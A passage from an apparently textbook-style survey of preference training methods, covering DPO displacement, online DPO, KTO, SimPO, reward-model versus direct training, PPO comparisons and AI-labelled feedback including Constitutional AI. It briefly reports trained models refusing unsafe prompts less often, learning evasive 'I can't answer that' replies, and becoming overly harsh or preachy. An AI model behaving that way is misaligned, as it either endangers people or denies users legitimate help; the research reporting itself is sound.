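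| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

The first row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other two rows, training on a correct label made the opposite answer more likely.

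Razin and colleagues trace this to the similarity of the two responses. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the DPO update pushes the model in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" overlap in meaning, and the subtraction removes much of what they share. What remains may have little to do with "No" and can even point towards "Yes".

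For longer responses, one study derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two responses in each pair, then trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also presents evidence that related meanings are part of the cause.

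*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation. If the chosen response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 1%, a small change in the rejected response's probability affects the DPO loss ten times as much as an equal change in the chosen one's. Lowering the rejected response's probability further is then the easier way to reduce the loss. The two explanations are compatible, but Razin and colleagues' is better supported because their score predicted which pairs would cause displacement.

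Their most worrying result is that DPO training intended to make models refuse unsafe prompts more often made them refuse less often. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge classified each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO training on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

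For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Choosing the worse refusal by mistake would hardly matter, so labelling errors are unlikely to have caused the fall in refusal rates. Breaking the ties at random also gave similar results. More likely, training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one and shifted probability to compliance. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.

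The models were small, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO's success at general instruction-following suggests displacement is often harmless. IPO also produced displacement in their experiments. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues try to remedy displacement by replacing the KL divergence in the penalty with other measures of distance.

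This result matters to anyone building a preference dataset because training on two nearly identical responses can push the policy towards something neither response contains, even when the label is correct. Such pairs are also hard to label.

### Offline and online DPO

Standard DPO is offline, meaning that the dataset is complete before training starts and the policy writes no responses during training. In Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe, the reference policy writes two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. But developers often reuse public datasets in which other models wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues. They first fine-tuned their starting model on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy would resemble the models that wrote the data.

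Offline training leaves new faults uncorrected. If the policy drifts towards a style that appears in no labelled pair, no labeller or reward model evaluates it. The two-stage method at least scores the policy's current outputs, even if the reward model is out of date.

Online DPO closes this gap by repeating a cycle. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a labeller, judge or reward model picks the preferred one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Lambert describes discriminator-guided DPO, a variant in which a reward model labels the new responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that online DPO converges in a simplified model. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Ma and colleagues found that DPO and PPO made similar updates when the pairs came from the policy's own distribution, but quite different updates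 when the pairs were spread evenly over all responses.

People can rarely label fast enough for this cycle, so the labels usually come from a model, and any bias in that model enters every new batch. Online DPO also isn't guaranteed to prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though Razin and colleagues used pairs generated by the same models they then trained. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more alike, and this similarity causes displacement.

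### KTO and SimPO

Two other variants change what the policy learns from its data. The first, *KTO* (2024), replaces pairs with single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Its loss compares each response with a baseline and treats desirable and undesirable responses separately, as *MR-Align* (2025) explains. Developers can therefore use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but this feedback shares the weakness of scores, since some users are stricter than others.

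*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and sets a target for the reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses. DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so length affects the size of its implicit reward. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the sum is about 1 for a response of 100 tokens and about 4 for one of 400. Averaging removes this effect, but any preference for longer responses in the labels remains.

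Lambert lists many more variants, but considers the choice among them far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Where developers use DPO

DPO spread first among open models. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the method appeared in May 2023, and that finding the right data and settings took until about autumn. Zephyr-β used DPO that October, followed by Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3. SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, still use it, training on the pairs of stronger and weaker Qwen responses described earlier. Research attention has since moved on. Lambert compares the excitement around DPO in 2024 to that around reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026, and DeepSeek-V4 uses reinforcement learning to train on its judge's scores.

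## Reward model or direct training on the same labels

In most experiments, the two-stage method does better than DPO. This is puzzling because both methods aim for the same ideal policy, so the same correct labels should give equally good models. A reward model can lose information from the labels but cannot add any, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). The responses that the policy generates during reinforcement learning contain no new information about what people prefer either.

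Both methods reach the ideal policy if the labels are unlimited, the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the ideal policy. A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights produces it exactly. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the methods perform equally well with any number of labels if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same rewards. With a KL penalty, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent the best fit to the labels. Real projects rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI, for example, trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

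### When a model is too weak

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, but allow either model to be too weak to represent its target. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy can represent the ideal policy | Policy is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | The methods tie | The two-stage method is at least as good, and sometimes better |
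| **Reward model is too weak** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can be better |

When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the policy for a wrong reward, which DPO avoids. When only the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the labels, which can be a worse policy. When both are too weak, the result depends on whether the reward model or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true reward.

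Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. In the weak-policy test, however, the two-stage method used the true reward, so that result doesn't include any error from learning a reward model.

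### How DPO inherits the choice of pairs

Gopalan and colleagues give an example of a weak policy in which DPO makes the best response less likely even though the labels are correct. There are three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

At the start θ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes both of them more likely than response 3.

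Suppose nearly all the labels compare responses 1 and 3. Response 1's reward is 1 higher than response 3's, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer it 73% of the time. DPO fits those labels best when response 1's implicit reward is also higher by 1. In this policy the difference in implicit reward is beta times θ, so θ becomes 1/beta. A positive θ makes response 2, the best of the three, less likely.

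Gopalan and colleagues analyse large values of beta, but the effect is easier to see with beta at 1:

| | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all labels compare 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all labels compare 1 and 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Two-stage method with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

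In the second row, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. In the third row, the same people with the same preferences mostly compare a different pair, and the policy improves.

The general rule is that DPO chooses, from the implicit rewards *r* that the policy can represent, the ones that minimise

$$\sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(a \succ a')\,\|\,p_r(a \succ a')\big)$$

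where *n* is the number of times people compared a pair, *p\** is how often they really prefer the first response and *p_r* is the rate that the implicit rewards predict. If the policy can fit every pair, all the terms reach zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts decide which pairs it fits well. DPO therefore inherits which pairs people compared as well as what they preferred, and developers often settle the pairs without much thought, by reusing whatever responses are available.

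A reward model that can give each response its own reward fits all three pairs at once, as long as response 2 appears in enough comparisons. A reward model too weak to do this has the same problem as DPO, because its loss also weights each pair by how often the pair appears in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of people's choices that the policy cannot represent. Without a constraint, they could fit all the choices by themselves and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter the two-stage solution. In the example, for large beta, this means the extra numbers for responses 1 and 2 must be equal. The best fit gives both an extra 1.5 over response 3, and the policy's implicit rewards are −0.5 for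 response 1 and +0.5 for response 2. The totals of 1, 2 and 0 match all the true differences, and the policy now favours response 2 whatever the counts.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains suggest that the problem also occurs beyond toy policies. But the comparison included only direct methods, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO matches the two-stage method in a real language model.

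### Why the policy has more to learn

A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy generates one token at a time, so at each step it has to reflect how good the likely continuations are. According to Shi and colleagues, this makes a policy more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity to fit its target.

Suppose that a response can begin with word A or word B. After B, the finished response always has a reward of 1. After A, the reference policy finishes well half the time, for a reward of 2, and badly half the time, for a reward of 0. With beta at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by

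$$\frac{0.5\,e^{2} + 0.5\,e^{0}}{e^{1}} \approx 1.54$$

Now suppose the reference policy finishes well after A only 10% of the time. The factor falls to 0.60, and training should make A less likely. The reward model's target is the same in both cases because the reward for each finished response is unchanged, but the policy's target also depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

The choice between a reward model and direct training matters most when labels are limited. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which the policy writes two tokens. Each choice is described by *d* features, but the true reward of the first token depends on only *k* of them. With *n* labels, the squared error of reward learning can fall to roughly *k* log *d*/*n*. DPO's error is at least on the order of *d*/*n* once *n* reaches about *d*², because the value of the continuations can depend on every feature.

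With 1,000 features, 50 of them relevant, and a million labels, these formulas give about 0.0003 for reward learning and 0.001 for DPO, ignoring constant factors, which is about a threefold advantage for reward learning. The 5% share of relevant features is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model.

Achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best set of features under a limit on their number, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical alternative, the paper guarantees only an error of about √(*k* log *d*/*n*), or 0.019 in this example, which is worse than DPO's. The proof therefore shows that the reward can be easier to learn, but not that ordinary reward-model training benefits. Shi and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000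 labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of labels fell.

### Ranking responses unlike the training data

DPO's implicit reward gives every response a score, so it can serve as a reward model. It can be compared directly with an explicit reward model trained on the same labels by counting how often each gives the preferred response the higher score.

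Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the implicit reward learned through direct preference optimisation. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three preference datasets. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, though the gap was modest. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

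Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to implicit rewards relying on exact wording. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which means they almost always scored the disagreeing response higher.

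An explicit reward model scores a response from an internal representation of the whole text, and responses with similar meanings have similar representations. The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. At each position, the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from others, including its synonyms. Training on "I agree" can therefore lower the implicit reward of another way of agreeing.

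In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. The explicit models' advantage is therefore greatest when familiar content is worded differently, which is common as a policy changes during training.

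Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation for the two-stage method's success. They argue that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn from the labels than a policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. Razin and colleagues dispute a stronger version of this claim, that DPO's implicit rewards rank answers badly because DPO must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

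The test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward correctly identified 99.3% of them in new networks, against 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though the policy could not produce a single correct route. This is possible because implicit rewards measure changes in probability. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, its implicit reward rises by 4.6 times beta, but the policy will still almost never produce it. The result rules out the stronger claim, though simple rewards may still be easier to learn from few labels.

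### PPO and DPO on the same labels

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and with PPO on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. On a separate reward model used only for evaluation, responses averaged 0.611 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's response won 42% of comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The gap was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. The responses used to fine-tune DPO's starting model were quite unlike those in the preference data. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before applying DPO, the safety rate rose to 71.8%.

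They also compared the methods on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, where PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. PPO's reward came from running each new program against test cases, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. Because the two methods received different information, the result shows the value of accurate scores for new responses but is weak evidence about the two losses.

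PPO's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6%. PPO with a small batch size reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the rewards, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised PPO's score to 44.4%. A DPO variant that used new responses solved 34.2%, so a researcher who ran PPO without these changes would have concluded that DPO was better.

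Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and used the same labels from each of five datasets. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7.

| Ability | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
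|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The small overall lead hides larger differences in both directions. On this evidence, PPO is a sensible choice for coding, but a developer who cares most about truthfulness has reason to choose DPO. A better reward model helped less than its accuracy suggested. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

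### The loss or the fresh responses

PPO and offline DPO differ in their training objectives and in whether the policy learns from its own new responses. Iterative DPO helps separate these effects because it keeps the DPO loss and adds the policy's new responses. In Xu and colleagues' version, a reward model labels the new pairs, so people supply no extra labels.

On hh-rlhf, iterative DPO scored 0.678, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Fresh responses scored by a reward model closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss. On SafeRLHF, four rounds of iterative DPO brought the safety rate to 99.9%, as high as PPO's. But PPO's responses were much more helpful, scoring 1.69 against −2.96, so fresh responses did not account for the whole difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper, also cites several studies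 in which DPO did much better when researchers collected new pairs from the updated model in every round.

The value of fresh responses depends on what scores them. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and then ran two rounds of iterative DPO. In one run an explicit reward model labelled the new responses, and in the other DPO's implicit reward did. Both were trained on the same original labels. The table shows how often the model's responses beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length.

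| Training | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.9% |
| Offline DPO | 10.1% |
| Two more rounds, labels from the implicit reward | 11.1% |
| Two more rounds, labels from an explicit reward model | 13.9% |

With the same loss, the extra rounds added only 1 point when the implicit reward supplied the labels, but nearly 4 when an explicit reward model did. This helps explain how a two-stage method can do better without new information from people. The reward model extends the original labels to new responses more accurately than the implicit reward does, and the policy benefits from that accuracy when it is trained on those responses.

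Fresh responses labelled by people add information. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and the two-stage method when the reward model and policy are too weak in the same way. In their proof, the labels for the new pairs come from the true preferences, so online DPO has labels that the other methods lack. They also show that these extra labels don't always help when only the policy is too weak.

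In a recent comparison, the choice of loss affected accuracy much less than online training did, at least in small models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 experiments on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of 20 DPO variants, each run five times, was a statistically significant improvement on the original DPO. Online reinforcement learning solved 58.0% of the problems and DPO solved 49.1%. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point and online training by about 9.

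Those estimates do not hold at every model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from the worst of the main preference losses to the best, at 85.8%, with DPO at 83.9% and KTO at 80.2%. Li did not run online reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the method's lead might shrink or grow in larger models. That lead disappeared on MATH, a harder benchmark, where all five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. Some of the differences on GSM8K came from whether a model wrote its answer in the required format. Since the answers to these problems are right or wrong, the results may not carry over to preferences about tone or helpfulness.

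### The effect of better preference data

Better preference data made more difference than the loss or online training in the general-purpose tests. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets. Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the SFT model scored 56.8 before DPO, so some datasets made it worse. The datasets differed greatly in size, but the choice of data still mattered more among four that the researchers cut to at most 60,908 pairs. Models trained with DPO on those four averaged between 56.7 and 61.0, a spread of 4.3 points, while PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points.

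How a dataset turns scores into labels can matter as much as the training method. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Using the average of the separate scores to pick the preferred response, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

Removing preference pairs can improve one quality and worsen another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF, removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8% and made its responses more helpful. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised the safety rate further, to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86 because the policy no longer learned which of two safe answers was more useful.

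A model can learn its labellers' bad preferences whether it is trained with a reward model or directly on their labels. Chatbot Arena collects votes from volunteers who compare chatbots, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. Training on its 2023 data reduced a model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, which uses the labels directly, and to 79.4 with PPO, which uses a reward model. The reward model reduced the effect, but much of it remained.

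## Replacing human labels with AI labels

Either training procedure passes on whatever preferences the labels contain, so it matters who or what provides them. An AI judge is much cheaper than human labellers and can label as many pairs as a developer wants, but its labels depend on the instructions in its prompt and on its own earlier training.

### How a judge produces a label

The judge is often a general-purpose language model with no special training in labelling. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave theirs a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text and two candidate responses. The prompt ended with words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token was "1" or "2". The researchers then read off the probabilities that the model assigned to those two tokens and rescaled them to add up to 1:

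$$p_1 = \frac{P(\text{“1”})}{P(\text{“1”}) + P(\text{“2”})}$$

Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the rest on other tokens. Then *p*₁ is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that response 1 won. Because judges can favour a response for its position, Lee and colleagues ran every pair again in the opposite order and averaged the results. If the same response gets 0.55 the second time, its final label is 0.65.

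A reward model can train directly on soft labels. A soft label of 0.8 sets the same target as 80 human choices out of 100, a reward gap of 1.39, and a label of 0.65 sets a target of 0.62. Unlike a single hard label, a soft label therefore gives the gap a finite target. But the 0.8 measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who agree. If a judge is 95% sure, the label is 0.95 even when people are evenly split.

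The prompt can also ask the judge to explain which response is better before it answers. Lee and colleagues added the explanation to the prompt and then read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. For summaries, asking for an explanation and giving detailed definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%. The best prompt for helpfulness asked for an explanation and gave short instructions (69.1% agreement), while the best one for harmlessness gave two worked examples and didn't ask for an explanation (72.1%). More elaborate prompts sometimes lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary instructions reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 sampled explanations also reduced it.

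People agree with one another on about 73% to 77% of these summary pairs. The judge's 78% agreement with human labels is slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human labeller was confident.

Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% of the time, from smallest to largest. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a way to get better labels from a small judge, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters. The judge first answers the question itself, then uses that answer as a reference to criticise the responses, and then chooses between them. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on some labelled data and uses it to label a much larger set. It argues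 that for some tasks the most capable models do not give much better feedback than weaker ones.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began with Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, who used AI labels for harmlessness only. Their reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. A model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.
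2. The same model criticises its response according to a written principle and rewrites it. This happens four times, each time with a randomly drawn principle.
3. SFT trains a pretrained model on the rewritten responses, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge picks the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles, again drawn at random.
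5. A reward model learns from these choices and the human helpfulness labels, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its scores.

In one example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first response recommends an app, and the rewritten one calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Under one principle, the judge picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in an ad hoc way for research, and wrote that a larger group of people should redevelop them.

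Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned first, it usually picked a winner in its reasoning, and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 60% label to a gap of 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The fix is crude because it treats clear and fairly clear cases almost alike, but the judge's near-certain probabilities had not reliably distinguished them.

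People influenced the harmlessness labels more than the name "AI feedback" suggests. They wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompt. They also provided the labels used to train the helpful model, which wrote and revised the first responses and, in the version with reasoning, served as the judge.

Crowd workers rated the resulting policies as more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was uneven because Anthropic had collected its human harmlessness labels under older instructions, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to prefer a response that explained its objection when both were equally harmless. This penalised the policies trained on human labels for evasiveness they had learned from those labels. The experiment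 shows that a short list of principles can replace many thousands of human labels about harm, but it leaves open whether labels from people given the new instructions would have worked as well.

With too much training, the AI-trained policy became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses, and thought the results improved. An advantage of AI labels is that a developer can change a principle and run the judge again, whereas changing the instructions for human labellers means paying for a new dataset.

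### Three ways to train on a judge's output

Constitutional AI used what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, which is the usual two-stage method with labels from an AI judge. The judge runs only while the dataset is being built, so it can be large and slow. The reward model has the same weaknesses as one trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues' second method, direct RLAIF or d-RLAIF, replaces the reward model with a judge that scores each new response from 1 to 10. The training program takes the probability of each of the ten scores, rescales these to add up to 1, and calculates the expected score:

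$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives a 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the expected score is 7.1. This is more informative than the single most likely score, because two responses that would both get a 7 can have different expected scores. The program then rescales the expected score to between −1 and 1, so 7.1 becomes about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear.

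Small differences in score can have large effects. Lee and colleagues' KL setting is equivalent to a beta of about 0.053. One point on the ten-point scale adds 0.22 to the reward, and with that beta, it multiplies a response's odds by about 68 under the ideal policy.

A judge that scores directly can't go stale the way a reward model does, because it was never fitted to an earlier policy's responses. It can still overrate a style it handles badly. It also has to run on every response throughout training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model.

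Scoring responses instead of comparing them may also change which one wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses were inconsistent with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

The third way is DPO on AI-labelled pairs. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the DPO experiments described earlier, shows how developers can produce such pairs in bulk. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason. The researchers put all four responses in the same prompt to try to keep the scoring consistent. The scores yield 340,025 pairs.

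The pool was designed to include models of different sizes from the same family. If one family had always given the best answers, a policy could have learned that family's style instead of what made the answers good.

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three more often, 68.6% of the time, as one would expect if much of the disagreement came from individual students' random errors.

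Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO rather than DPO, using a reward model fitted to UltraFeedback and other data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's average win rate on three tests rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 had also written the labels, so the researchers had people judge 266 comparisons. People preferred the policy's responses 64.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 67.3% of the time. The averages are close, but on one of the tests, UltraChat, the policy won 61.0% of the time according to GPT-4 and only 46.3% according to people.

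DPO normally uses hard labels, which record an uncertain choice as a definite win. One remedy is to discard the uncertain pairs. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge label 382 pairs twice and kept the 307 on which its two verdicts agreed. This method cannot detect a bias that affects both verdicts in the same way.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

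Lee and colleagues made the main early comparison of RLAIF and RLHF. They took existing human preference datasets for three tasks (summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train the smallest PaLM 2 model with REINFORCE. The two resulting policies therefore differed mainly in whether their preference labels came from humans or an AI.

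People ranked the policies' responses on the summary and helpfulness tasks, and the table gives the resulting win rates. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% |
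| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge the size of the policy, against SFT | 68% | 59% | – |
| d-RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% |

Length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, equally for human and AI labels. Adjusting for length hardly changed the helpfulness results. Evaluators rated the harmlessness of each response separately, because many pairs were equally safe. They considered 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model.

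These results are surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy on held-out human labels was 74.2% versus 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% versus 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% versus 72.1% for harmlessness. The human-trained models had an advantage because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. They may have partly learned the habits of those particular labellers, which would raise their accuracy without improving the policy.

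Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that reward model accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. They trained two summarisation policies on AI labels from different prompts. The labels from the better prompt agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the others 76.1%. Evaluators preferred the first policy's summaries 59% of the time, even though its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). The experiment compared only one pair of policies, so it is weak evidence that a two-point gain in agreement usually has such a large effect.

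The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, the policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from 71% with the large judge. The small judge agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on its labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time. The two figures come from different pairs of summaries and are not strictly comparable, but they fit the earlier point that a reward model can average out random errors in its labels.

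Direct scoring (d-RLAIF) did better again. In 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length, evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model on the small judge's labels. On helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy beat its starting point 66% of the time, so the gain can't have come from a stronger model. The judge must have identified better responses more often than it wrote them.

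Combining human and AI labels did not help. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations that might work, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses.

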